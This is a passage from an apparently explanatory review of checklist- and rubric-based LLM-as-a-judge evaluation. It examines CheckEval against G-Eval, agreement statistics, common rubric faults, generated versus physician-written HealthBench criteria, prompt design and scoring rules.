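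Lee and colleagues also split the texts at a human rating of 3. CheckEval's advantage over G-Eval was larger on the higher-rated texts, where its correlation for fluency was 0.34, compared with 0.16 for G-Eval. This matters because current models mostly write fluent text. On the lower-rated texts, CheckEval did worse than G-Eval on fluency and groundedness.

For fluency, CheckEval suggests that the problem may lie in the human ratings. SummEval defines fluency in terms of formatting and grammar, but the raters often seemed to judge how readable a summary was overall, so a checklist that follows the definition closely can agree less with the raters' scores. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a related result for checklists that a model wrote for individual requests. Questions that didn't track human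 scores often matched criteria that people had written.

Lee and colleagues attribute the weak results on groundedness to the yes-or-no format. A poor reply gets a no on most questions, so the scores cluster near the bottom and don't separate bad replies from very bad ones. The lack of a question about the supplied fact may also be a cause. On groundedness, all three large open models did worse with the checklist than with G-Eval across all replies.

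One example from Topical-Chat shows what the separate answers add. Two people are discussing a concert by the band Creed that was so bad that four audience members sued. The reply being evaluated says "I think it was really cool". The human raters gave it full marks for naturalness, G-Eval gave it 2 out of 5, and CheckEval gave it 0.88, with a yes to seven of the eight questions shown. The one no was for whether each sentence relates to the topic. G-Eval may have given a low score because of the same odd remark, but its single score doesn't show the reason. Lee and colleagues point out that CheckEval's score is closer to the human one, but this is weak evidence for the method because almost any grammatical reply would pass most of these questions.

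### Agreement between judges

Lee and colleagues consider agreement between judges their most important result. Across all twelve judges on SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09 for G-Eval, 0.08 for SEEval and 0.48 for CheckEval. CheckEval's alpha was 0.67 among the three large open models but only 0.24 among the three small ones. The pattern was similar on Topical-Chat, where CheckEval's alpha was 0.45 across all judges, 0.67 among the large models and 0.17 among the small ones.

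Judges can agree more easily on two answers than on five scores, so the yes-or-no format alone could produce some of this gain. To check, Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's scores on SummEval to yes or no, once counting 3 as a no and once as a yes. G-Eval's alpha across all judges rose only from 0.09 to 0.11. They conclude that the difference comes from the checklist and not just from the format.

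Something is wrong with these alphas, though. After the conversion, G-Eval's best three judges have an alpha of 0.07 and a kappa of 0.47. The two should be almost equal for yes-or-no answers from the same raters on the same items, as they are for CheckEval. Missing or unreadable answers could cause such a gap if the two calculations handled them differently, but Lee and colleagues don't explain it.

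The kappa results are less extreme. Across all judges, G-Eval's kappa rises from 0.19 to 0.28 after the conversion, compared with 0.48 for CheckEval, so the format accounts for about a third of the original gap. Among the large models, G-Eval reaches 0.46 and CheckEval 0.67. CheckEval is still well ahead, but by much less than the gap between 0.09 and 0.48.

G-Eval's agreement figures also measure agreement on a single score for each dimension, while CheckEval's appear to measure agreement on individual answers. Mixing questions that are easy and hard to satisfy can by itself raise agreement on individual answers. Suppose two judges answer two questions about many summaries. Each judge says yes to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 10% of the time, choosing the summaries at random. Within each question, kappa is zero. If we pool the answers, the judges agree 82% of the time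 (0.9² + 0.1²), while chance agreement is only 50% because half of all answers are yes. Kappa is then 0.64, even though neither judge's answers depend on the summary.

Real judges don't answer at random, but this effect might help explain the result for relevance. Even the small models had an alpha of 0.67 on the relevance questions, but only 0.08 on coherence and 0.02 on consistency. If they were that good at recognizing relevant summaries, we would expect a clearer gain in correlation with people. Comparing the judges' total scores for each summary would be a fairer test.

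G-Eval's low agreement also seems to depend on the older models used as judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave its prompts to five newer models and found an alpha of 0.54 on SummEval. Their version of alpha penalizes near misses on the scale less, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.09, but the newer models still agreed fairly well on marks from 1 to 5. When Han and Kim rewrote SummEval's own guidelines as lists of smaller criteria but still asked for one mark, alpha fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56, so any benefit of a checklist probably requires a separate answer to each question.

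### People answering the same questions

Lee and colleagues also asked three people with at least doctoral-level training in computer science to answer every checklist question, across all four dimensions, for 20 SummEval summaries chosen to cover a wide range of quality. These people's checklist scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the original expert ratings. The scores from the three large open models had correlations of 0.72 or 0.73 with the people's checklist scores.

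The correlation of 0.69 suggests that the checklist measures much the same thing as the original ratings, though not exactly. With only 20 summaries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.87. A sample with both very good and very bad summaries also makes a high correlation easier to reach. For both reasons, the slightly higher figures for the models don't show that they agree with the checklist more closely than the checklist agrees with the experts.

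In a second study, three trained people answered the relevance questions for 100 summaries. Their kappa was 0.53, and it fell to 0.49 when the three large models were added as raters. Lee and colleagues describe this as high agreement, but the people agreed with each other less than the models did. The models' kappa on the same questions was 0.88, though that was measured on the whole dataset.

The figure for all six raters also doesn't show how far the people and the models differed. Six raters form 15 pairs: three of two people, three of two models, and nine of one person and one model. If the models agreed as closely on these 100 summaries as on the full set, and if we treat kappa as an average over pairs, the mixed pairs would have had a kappa of only about 0.35. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the models shared an interpretation of relevance that the people did not. Han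 and Kim likewise found that clarifying disputed criteria made judges agree more without bringing them detectably closer to the experts.

### The seed questions do most of the work

To find out which steps matter, Lee and colleagues removed them one at a time and averaged the correlations with human ratings:

| Version | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Full CheckEval | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Without filtering | 0.48 | 0.54 |
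| Without the added questions | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Removing the added questions cuts SummEval's four lists from 113 questions to the 15 seed questions that people wrote, but lowers the correlation by only 0.02. G-Eval's average correlation is 0.40, so the seed questions alone provide about three quarters of CheckEval's gain over G-Eval.

The added questions may help partly by making the score finer. Four fluency questions allow only five scores, the same number as a scale from 1 to 5, while 35 questions allow 36. More possible scores mean fewer ties, which can improve a correlation even if the extra questions add little information. Lee and colleagues don't report agreement between judges for the short lists, so the added questions could matter more for agreement.

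Filtering removed only nine of 122 questions for SummEval and one of 106 for Topical-Chat. The human reviewers thought it should have removed one or two more per dimension, mostly because they overlapped with others. When Lee and colleagues deleted these as well, Mistral-Large's correlation didn't change on SummEval and fell by less than 0.001 on Topical-Chat. The reviewers judged that over 90% of the questions GPT-4o had added met the requirements. The model can evidently write many acceptable questions, but most of them repeat, in more detail, what the seed questions already measure.

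The test doesn't show that people are needed to write the seed questions, because the researchers didn't compare their 15 questions with 15 written by a model.

### Long texts, broad qualities and new tasks

A single yes-or-no answer doesn't describe an uneven text well. Lee and colleagues give the example of a response that is coherent in its first half and unclear in its second, and they expect this problem to grow in texts two or three times as long as those they tested. *HelloBench* (2024), a test of long text generation, lets the judge give each checklist item one of five scores between 0 and 1. This allows partial credit but brings back the unclear boundaries between scores that CheckEval was meant to remove. Asking the same question about each part of the text would avoid those unclear boundaries but require many more answers.

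Some qualities also depend on the text as a whole. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that, on tasks that require a complete answer, judges that used a detailed rubric to give one overall score did better than judges that answered many small questions. A judge can answer yes to every small question and still overlook something that none of them covers. FineSurE deals with this by listing the required facts for each source, but a fixed list like CheckEval's can't, because it has to suit every article.

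Lee and colleagues say it is hard to predict how much work a checklist for a new task will take to build. They propose creating a large bank of ready-made questions from which software could assemble one. The related *AutoChecklist* (2026) provides ten ready-made pipelines, based on published methods, for generating and scoring checklists. Running a finished checklist is comparatively cheap. Scoring all 1,600 SummEval summaries cost about $66 with GPT-4 Turbo and $1.30 with GPT-4o-mini.

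Other researchers doubt that people should define the parts of a dimension by hand. *Think Together and Work Better* (2024) instead combines ideas from people and language models, who think aloud about the text. *Ask, Don’t Judge* goes further and has a model derive all the yes-or-no questions from the task's prompt. It reports results on SummEval, Topical-Chat and QAGS that match or exceed G-Eval's. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, the method's average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.563 with a Claude model as the judge, slightly above CheckEval's best.

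The results can't be compared directly because the judges differ, but this one still casts doubt on the claim that people have to choose the sub-dimensions. Some human work remains, since someone still has to describe in the prompt what a good text should do. Relevance was again the weak point, and G-Eval with GPT-4 did better on it.

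## Writing a new checklist for each request

With CheckEval, a judge answers the same questions about every summary, so the questions have to be general. Requests to a chat assistant are often more specific, for example "write a 100-word apology that mentions the refund". A general list can cover grammar and clarity, but it can't include the refund or the word limit, because most other requests have neither. A 300-word answer that doesn't mention the refund could pass every item.

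In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) tested how much specific criteria help, using requests from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote criteria. Several judges compared a physician's answer with a deliberately bad one, using no criteria, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by many requests, or the criteria for that request. They picked the physician's answer most often with the request's own criteria. With more general criteria, both answers often passed and tied. The task was fairly easy, though, because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy the criteria of other requests chosen at random. Many of these answers probably didn't address the question, which judges can easily detect with a specific list.

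### A good checklist and a bad one

Suppose a shop wants to send the apology to a customer. A usable checklist has four items:

1. Does the text apologize to the customer?
2. Does it mention the refund?
3. Is it between 90 and 110 words long?
4. Does it avoid made-up details about the refund, such as an amount or a date?

The first three items come from the wording of the request. The user would expect the fourth without saying so, since an invented date could commit the shop to it. The range in the third item is a choice, and a stricter evaluator might allow only 98 to 102 words. But once the range is fixed, two people who count correctly will give the same answer.

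A bad checklist for the same request could look like this:

| Item | Fault |
|---|---|
| Does the text apologize and mention the refund? | Two questions in one, so an answer that does only one of them gets nothing |
| Is the tone appropriate? | Vague, because judges can differ on what is appropriate |
| Does the text say sorry? | Overlaps with the first item |
| Does the text consist of sentences? | Almost any answer would pass |
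| Does it begin with "Dear customer"? | Too rigid, because the user didn't ask for this |

The list also has no item about length. An answer that opens with "Dear customer" and apologizes politely for 250 words without mentioning the refund fails only the first item and scores 0.8. An answer that does everything the user wanted but opens with "Dear Ms. Hall" fails only the last item and also scores 0.8. On the good list, the second answer scores 1.0 and the first scores 0.5. Even 0.5 is too high, because the first answer gets one of its two yeses for not making up refund details, which it avoids only by never mentioning the refund.

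Almost any answer would also pass the first item on the good list, because a model told to apologize nearly always does. Unlike the item about sentences, that item is still worth keeping, because a text without an apology would be useless to the shop.

Chen and colleagues name four properties of an effective rubric: explicit wording, a clear structure, independent parts, and criteria that another evaluator could apply with the same result. The bad list clearly lacks the last two. However, a list can have all four and still leave out the word limit.

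### How common the faults are

Faults like these are widespread in published rubrics. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, had three experts criticize 85 rubrics from five collections. GPT-5.2 proposed a first list of faults based on the experts' comments, and the experts revised it over four rounds until further rubrics no longer added anything. The final list has eight faults. The table gives the share of rubrics with each one:

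| Fault | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective: vague terms such as "clear" or "appropriate" | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic: several requirements in one item | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded: facts to check, but nothing to check them against | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid: a wrong or needlessly strict requirement | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant criteria | 26% | 23% |
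| Low signal: good and bad answers get similar scores | 21% | 40% |
| Hackable: padding or other tricks earn a high score | 0% | 13% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that models write broad but imprecise rubrics, while people write more precise ones that are more often too strict. They recommend having a model draft the rubric and an expert correct it.

The percentages are only a rough guide because they are based on just 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, and the two groups come from different collections with different requests. Both human-written collections consist of checklists, but only one of the three model-written collections does. The other two contain general principles or running text, which are likely to be vaguer and to combine several requirements no matter who writes them.

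The three experts agreed fairly well on which faults each rubric had, with an average kappa of 0.64, but this was measured on only ten rubrics. They agreed least on whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid. In the two collections with human preferences, a judge was more likely to disagree with people when its rubric had more faults, but the correlation was only 0.16.

A later version of the paper drops "low signal", treats misaligned and rigid as separate faults, and adds badly chosen weights. For that version, Qi and colleagues also deliberately damaged 60 sound rubrics and had GPT-5.5 rate the criteria. Merging pairs of criteria raised the relevance ratings, and after some criteria were deleted, the remaining ones still looked fine individually. A reviewer who checks items one by one can therefore easily miss both faults, and needs to compare the whole list with the request.

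In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured how much the non-atomic fault changes scores. They used HealthBench Professional, in which physicians wrote 1,135 criteria for 525 medical conversations. Some of these criteria require "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". They split each of those into separate items, divided its points equally among them, and had the same model grade the same answers again.

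Suppose a criterion worth 6 points covers three facts and is split into three criteria worth 2 points each, one per fact. If the original criterion requires all three facts, an answer that gives two of them gets 0 points before the split and 4 afterwards. If it requires at least one, an answer that gives one gets 6 points before the split and 2 afterwards.

The real scores moved in the same directions. In the conversations with such criteria, splitting "all of" criteria raised the average score by 18.9 points out of 100, while splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered it by 8 to 16 points, depending on which models answered and graded. The ranking of six models didn't change, so this fault matters more for reporting an absolute score than for choosing between models.

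Splitting an item also doesn't always correct it. If a shop may offer either a refund or a replacement, an answer that offers one is enough, but separate items would penalize it for omitting the other. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physician may have intended "at least one of".

Models weren't reliable at finding the faults. Five models each flagged between 11% and 30% of the same criteria as non-atomic. They agreed poorly on which criteria had each type of fault, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30. They agreed much more when applying the criteria to answers, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.88. Qi and colleagues report F1 scores of up to 0.925 for models that detect faults. Their highest score was for subjective wording, which is so common that flagging every rubric would score about 0.84.

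### Written by people or by a model

The best-known set of checklists written by hand is InFoBench, which Qin and colleagues published in 2024. Furuhashi and colleagues count 2,500 items for its 500 instructions, or about five each. For an instruction to write a recommendation letter of about 250 words, one item is whether the letter is about that long.

Checklists for longer tasks take far more work to write. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 requests for research reports, each with 20 to 43 criteria. One person wrote the request and the criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made a final check. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per request. The researchers didn't let a model draft the criteria because people reviewing its draft may accept it too readily.

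Writing a checklist by hand for every message to a chat assistant would be too expensive. TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model instead. Given the request and some example checklists, the model writes two to eight yes-or-no questions. A judge then answers them for each response, and the results can also help a model revise its own response. WildBench, a set of tasks based on real users' requests, uses GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to write five to ten checklist items per task.

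*AutoChecklist* combines procedures like these in one software library. A generator writes the items using one of five strategies, a refiner revises them, and a scorer applies them to the text. Users can add other procedures by supplying new prompts. The developers report that the scores agree significantly with human preferences and ratings, but this standard is easy to meet, since a judge without a checklist usually meets it too.

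### Do generated checklists help the judge?

Furuhashi and colleagues compared judges with and without checklists. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

| Method | Instructions to GPT-4o | Average items for paired answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Write precise yes-or-no questions that are clearly relevant to the request | 4.6 |
| Specify | Also consider what a correct answer might contain | 5.1 |
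| Half length | Write half as many items as the baseline | 2.3 |
| Extra length | Write one and a half times as many | 7.0 |
| Self-refine | Rate and criticize the baseline list, then rewrite it | 4.6 |
| Ticking | Follow TICK's prompt, without its examples | 4.9 |

The Specify method can put the solution into the checklist. For a request to differentiate 2x² + 5x, a baseline item checked whether the response applies the power rule correctly to 2x², while a Specify item checked whether it arrives at 4x + 5. The Specify item has the same advantages and risks as the reference answers in FLASK.

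The eight judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one test they chose the better answer in 885 pairs from LLMBar, a collection in which human annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. In the other they rated 250 InFoBench answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with the rounded average of three experts' ratings. Each judge evaluated everything ten times. When given a checklist, the judge first marked each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then gave its own overall verdict. The study tests whether a checklist helps a judge reach a verdict, but it doesn't test using the share of yes answers as the score, as CheckEval does.

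Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a checklist is needed only when a judge's verdict is uncertain. They first ran each judge ten times without a checklist and measured how much the verdicts varied. For pairs, they counted the votes for the less popular answer, so a split of seven to three counted as 3. For ratings, they used the standard deviation. They then applied the checklist only where the variation reached a chosen threshold.

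For pairs, this selective use made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B accounted for six each, Qwen2.5-7B for five and Qwen2.5-32B for three. The other four judges showed no significant difference with any method. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the judges that benefited include both the strongest and one of the smallest.

In describing the significance test, the researchers don't say which threshold they used. They tried five thresholds for pairs, and choosing the best one on the same data would exaggerate the benefit. Using checklists selectively doesn't save much computation, because the judge has to evaluate each pair repeatedly to determine whether it needs one.

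For ratings, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. This is not strong evidence against checklists, because even a real improvement in the judge would be hard to detect with only 250 answers and inconsistent expert ratings. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with each other on the easier half of the instructions and 0.52 on the harder half.

No method of writing checklists was best for every judge and task. In pairwise comparisons, Ticking worked best for three judges, Specify for two, Self-refine for two, and changing the checklist length for one. For ratings, Specify and Self-refine again did well, though each for a partly different set of judges than in the pairwise comparisons. The published ratings results list longer checklists as both the best and the worst method for Gemma-2-27B, which must be a mistake.

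In pairwise comparisons, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, though adding one helped the smaller models only a little. On ratings, four judges did worst with the baseline checklist, so a plain generated checklist can be worse than none. It makes sense to test one with the intended judge and task before using it.

### Good items that lower agreement

To find out which items help, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Qwen2.5-7B judge the answers again. They called an item negative if removing it brought the judge's score closer to the human score. In the checklists that had made agreement clearly worse, about 40% of the items were negative, though most had only a small effect.

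Many of the items that lowered agreement were reasonable questions. The researchers compared 158 generated items for InFoBench with 116 that people had written for the same instructions. Of the 102 generated items that had lowered agreement the most, 75 (74%) matched a human-written item, compared with 29 of the 56 that had raised it (52%). On manual inspection, 92 of the 102 were usable.

Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent and often don't follow clear criteria. The experts' low agreement with each other supports that view. But errors by the judge may also contribute, because a small model can answer a good question wrongly or give it too much weight in its overall verdict.

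Some items also look reasonable but can fail a correct response. One instruction was to identify the programming language of a short piece of code. Two generated items checked whether the response recognizes the "printf" function as typical of C and the syntax as typical of C-style languages. A response that just says "C" is correct but would fail both. Qwen2.5-7B's rating matched the human rating without a checklist, but moved away from it with this one.

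The labels may be unstable. For a request to make an email more professional, four of the methods produced the same item, "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?" It counted as helpful in two checklists, harmful in one and neutral in one. Whether an item helps therefore seems to depend on the other items, the answer or chance, so a list of "good" items from one study may not be much use in another.

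Of the 116 human-written items, 49 had no counterpart among the items GPT-4o generated, and these were mostly about the format of the output. This weakness is surprising because format requirements are often stated in the request and easy to check. The generated items without a human counterpart often covered things that the request only implied.

### Generated criteria beside a physician's

Dhole compared generated criteria more directly with those written by physicians. Qwen3-14B, an open model, wrote criteria for HealthBench requests and gave each one positive or negative points. Dhole counted a physician's criterion as missed if no generated criterion was similar enough to it, and a generated criterion as invented if it resembled none of the physician's.

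With a similarity threshold of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own counted as invented. With a threshold of 0.1, only 9% counted as invented, so the figures depend heavily on what counts as similar. An invented criterion isn't necessarily wrong, because the physician may have overlooked something.

In one request, a woman in labor at a small rural health post without surgical facilities asked what to do if there were complications. The physician's criteria name particular complications, such as a breech position or heavy bleeding. They also penalize advice that a woman in labor couldn't carry out by herself. The model's ten criteria are more general. One, for example, is that the response should give clear steps for arranging transport.

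They also have a worse fault, which Dhole doesn't discuss. Negative points are meant for bad behavior, but all five of the model's negative criteria describe good behavior. One subtracts 5 points if the response avoids suggesting home treatment without professional care. The five positive criteria total 17 points and the five negative ones −17, so a response that meets all ten scores 0. If the model often made this mistake, that would help explain why physician-written answers averaged −0.04 with the generated criteria and 0.37 with the physicians' own.

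Dhole's remedy, RubricRAG, is to find similar requests that already have physicians' criteria and include them in the prompt as examples. With 20 examples, the share of missed criteria fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of invented ones fell to 42%. The next table gives the Spearman correlation between the scores from generated and physician-written criteria on 300 requests:

| What the model received | Correlation | Average score |
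|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| 20 random examples | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 20 similar examples, model reasons first | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 20 similar examples, no reasoning | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Even random examples brought the average score close to the physicians' 0.37, probably because they showed the model how to use negative points. Similar examples raised the correlation further, to 0.55, but the two lists still often rank answers differently. These results come from one fairly small generator, so a stronger model might need the examples less.

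Similar examples also led to more repetition, raising the share of overlapping pairs of criteria from 13% to 17%. For the woman in labor, the new list gives 10 points for advising an emergency transfer and takes away 10 for failing to stress it, so a response that omits the transfer can score 20 points lower. A model that closely imitates human criteria will also copy their faults. The physician's list counts the transfer twice too, giving 10 points for telling her about an urgent transfer and taking away 10 for failing to advise her to prepare for one.

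### Letting a model elaborate the criteria

As a compromise, people could write short criteria and have a model make them more precise, which would take less human work. Sharma and colleagues tested this on ResearchRubrics. A model added qualifications and examples to each criterion, and a judge applied the criteria to research reports from three systems. They measured agreement with human experts by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

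With yes-or-no answers, agreement fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on which system had written the reports. That is close to the score of about 0.5 that flipping a coin would give. Sharma and colleagues describe the loss as 15 to 20%, but across all their results it was 15 to 22 points on a 100-point scale, or 26 to 34% of the original agreement.

They suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. The experts appear to have answered the original questions, in which case the judge was answering different ones. For example, "Does it mention the refund?" could become "Does it clearly explain the refund, including how and when the customer will receive it?" A judge could answer the longer question correctly and still disagree with an expert who answered the shorter one. The test therefore shows that a model's elaboration can change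 what a criterion measures, but it doesn't show that models write bad criteria when they start from the request.

In CheckEval, by contrast, elaborating the questions slightly improved the correlation with human judgments. But CheckEval added the narrower questions to the human seed questions, whereas here the longer criteria replaced the originals.

Agreement with the experts rose by 0.01 to 0.04 when a criterion included a few short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy.

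## Asking the questions and combining the answers

The same checklist can give the same text different scores, depending on how evaluators ask the questions and combine the answers. For example, they can give the judge the four items for the shop's apology in one prompt or in four, with or without asking for reasons.

### One prompt or one for each question

Asking all the questions in one prompt takes less computation because the judge reads the text only once, but the answers may influence each other. Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RocketEval* with five open models from 2024. They put the questions into a conversation, set all the earlier answers to yes or all to no, and checked whether the judge's next answer changed. The next answer changed more often when there were more earlier answers, and smaller models were less consistent.

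In a pilot for CheckEval, Lee and colleagues noticed no real difference between asking each question in its own call and asking them all in one call. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found a large difference in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using 250 InFoBench responses that experts had scored with yes-or-no items. GPT-4o's answers had a Kendall correlation of 0.464 with the experts' when each item had its own call, but 0.167 when one call covered all the items. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation dropped from 0.445 to 0.166. In the single call, the answers were heavily skewed towards yes.

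The effect was less consistent on student essays, which the judges scored for four or five qualities each. With Llama, separate calls were significantly better in 11 of 13 comparisons and never significantly worse. With GPT-4o, they were significantly better in six and significantly worse in four.

Newer judges seem less sensitive to whether questions are asked separately or together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three inexpensive 2026 models answer 5,003 questions about human-labeled texts, first one at a time and then with each text's whole rubric in one prompt. Accuracy was practically equal (within 5 points) in 16 of 27 comparisons, clearly different in four and inconclusive in seven. The single prompt was about 6 points better in two of the four, both on essays by English learners, and about 5 points worse in the other two. Only the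 gains on essays remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

These rubrics averaged between two and ten items per text, and the judge had to explain every answer even in the single prompt. The result may not hold for a list as long as CheckEval's 35 fluency questions.

Asking each question separately took almost five times as many requests as putting the whole rubric in one prompt, but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge generates, and it has to answer and explain every item either way. A failed request also loses fewer answers when it covers one question. One judge lost 24 answers in five failed whole-rubric requests, but only nine in nine failed single-question requests. Separate calls are therefore safer for a weak judge or a long list, but a single prompt is reasonable for a strong judge and a short list.

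### Reasons and repeated runs

A language model writes its reply in order, so a stated reason can influence the answer only if it comes first. A reason given afterwards may help a person check the answer, but it may also just be a justification for a wrong answer.

Han and Kim give an example with a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response made up entirely of such questions and marked the criterion as met. In its explanation, it wrote that the response should fail but concluded that "the criteria is met (meaning it fails the rubric requirement)". Han and Kim describe the explanation as coming before the verdict, although in the printed reply it comes after. Either way, the criterion's negative wording probably contributed to the mistake.

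Asking a model to give reasons before it scores helps little when the criteria are clear. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5. When it received scoring criteria and a reference answer, its correlation with human ratings was 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without. When it received neither, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. A precise checklist item is closer to having criteria and a reference answer than to having neither, though the study didn't test yes-or-no items or reasons given after the answer.

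Many recent models also reason internally before they reply. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten such models judge whether answers to difficult exam questions matched the known solutions. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium did not affect accuracy, but average accuracy was 96.5%, which left little room for improvement. The judges' own near-unanimous verdicts also served as the correct labels for 553 of the 600 answers, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.

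Running the judge several times helps if its errors are random. If it answers an item correctly 70% of the time, independently in each run, the majority of three runs is correct 78% of the time. If it misunderstands the item, it will probably give the same wrong answer every time.

Small models can be very unstable. Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2-1.5B contradicted itself on more than half of the checklist questions within three runs. Recent judges are steadier on yes-or-no questions. In Han and Kim's repeated runs on HealthBench, the five judges changed their answer in 0% to 9.9% of comparisons between two runs, depending on the judge and the wording of the rubric.

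For ratings from 1 to 5, Yamauchi and colleagues found that the average of five GPT-4o runs had a correlation of 0.666 with human ratings, compared with 0.635 for a single run without randomness. The majority rating reached only 0.647, probably because it can't fall between two points on the scale.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) combined three or five runs of the same judge on a mixture of yes-or-no questions, scales and categories. This raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash by at most 1.1 points and lowered that of GPT-5.4-nano by 2 to 4 points. They tested each setup only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

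### How much to explain to the judge

Detailed instructions seemed to make little difference in *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), which compared prompts that only named a quality, such as coherence, with prompts that also defined it and explained what each score meant. Across eight datasets, GPT-4-Turbo's average correlation with human ratings was 0.468 with the name alone and 0.469 with the full description. Llama 3 8B's rose from 0.294 to 0.352, but Phi-3-Medium's fell from 0.367 to 0.334.

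A model's training data already contains many uses of the word "coherence", so a description of it may add little. The descriptions helped more on two collections of stories, which were judged on some less familiar qualities, such as surprise. On one collection, the average correlation across judges rose from 0.273 to 0.340 when the descriptions were included.

Yamauchi and colleagues found a larger benefit from criteria that people had written for particular tasks. Removing these criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.666 to 0.591. But describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. This suggests that even short instructions help when they give the judge model information it couldn't infer.

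Examples can also provide such information. Huynh and colleagues gave the judge three sample essays with their scores, along with more context. Compared with separate calls alone, this significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement with people in all 13 comparisons. With Llama, it significantly improved agreement in two and worsened it in three. It made no significant difference for either model on InFoBench, where the examples came from other instructions with different checklist items.

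Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics lower agreement, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared only three essay assignments, and both judges agreed least with people on the assignment with the most complex overall rubric. The essays and the graders' rubrics also differed between assignments, so complexity may not be the cause.

In 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff again found that the benefit depends on the task. Longer prompts with examples raised the judges' agreement with human toxicity ratings from an alpha of 0.910 to 0.941. Alpha stayed at about 0.96 when the judges rated whether a sentence was positive or negative, which people also rated more consistently than toxicity.

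When the judges checked exam answers, more detailed prompts rarely changed their accuracy but made them much stricter. Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all errors, fell by 28.9 percentage points. For example, a judge might make ten errors with each prompt. With the less detailed prompt, it accepts seven wrong answers and rejects three correct ones. With the more detailed prompt, it accepts four wrong answers and rejects six correct ones. Its accuracy is the same, but six fewer answers pass. Scores from before and after a prompt change are therefore not directly comparable, even if the judge is equally accurate.

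### Three scoring rules

The simplest rule counts every item equally:

score = items answered yes / all items

If some items matter more, each can have a weight:

score = total weight of items answered yes / total weight of all items

Suppose a checklist has one vital item and four minor ones. Text A meets the four minor items but misses the vital one, and text B meets the vital item and two minor ones:

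| Weight of the vital item | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, like the others | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 5 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

The two texts tie when the vital item has a weight of 2, and B wins with any higher weight. So the ranking depends on a weight somebody has to choose, often without much evidence. Even with a weight of 5, A still gets almost half the points. If a text is useless without the vital item, it makes more sense to treat that item as a requirement and give A zero.

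A third rule adds items with negative points for faults:

score = total points of items answered yes / total of the positive points

Suppose we add a sixth question, worth −4 points, about whether the text contains made-up details. If B contains any, its score falls from 7/9 to 3/9, or 0.33. The denominator excludes the negative points so that a text that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. This penalty subtracts the same amount however good the rest of the text is, whereas the length penalty in QAPyramid multiplies the whole score.

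Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software uses this rule and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If A contains made-up details, it scores 0/9. A text that meets only two minor items and has the same fault would get −2/9, which the software raises to 0. The limit keeps scores easy to read but makes some bad texts indistinguishable by score.

Negative points also allow simpler questions. The checklist can ask whether a text contains made-up details, rather than whether it avoids them, and the software subtracts points if the answer is yes. The judge then doesn't have to work out that finding a fault means answering no.

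### Items that don't apply and items that repeat

Some questions don't apply to every text. A judge might answer yes to six of ten items, no to two and "not applicable" to two. The score is then 0.60 (6/10) if the "not applicable" items count as failures, or 0.75 (6/8) if they are excluded. Autorubric offers both options, as well as partial credit.

How to score a question that doesn't apply depends on why it doesn't apply. A question about the accuracy of quotations should be dropped if the text has no quotations and doesn't need any. If the text should have had quotations, dropping the question could reward the omission, unless another question checks that they are there.

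In the earlier example, an apology that was too long and never mentioned the refund scored 0.5, partly because it contained no made-up refund details. If the judge marks the item on made-up details "not applicable" and it is excluded from the score, the apology has one yes out of three, or 0.33. This is fairer, and the omission still lowers the score because a separate item covers whether the refund is mentioned.

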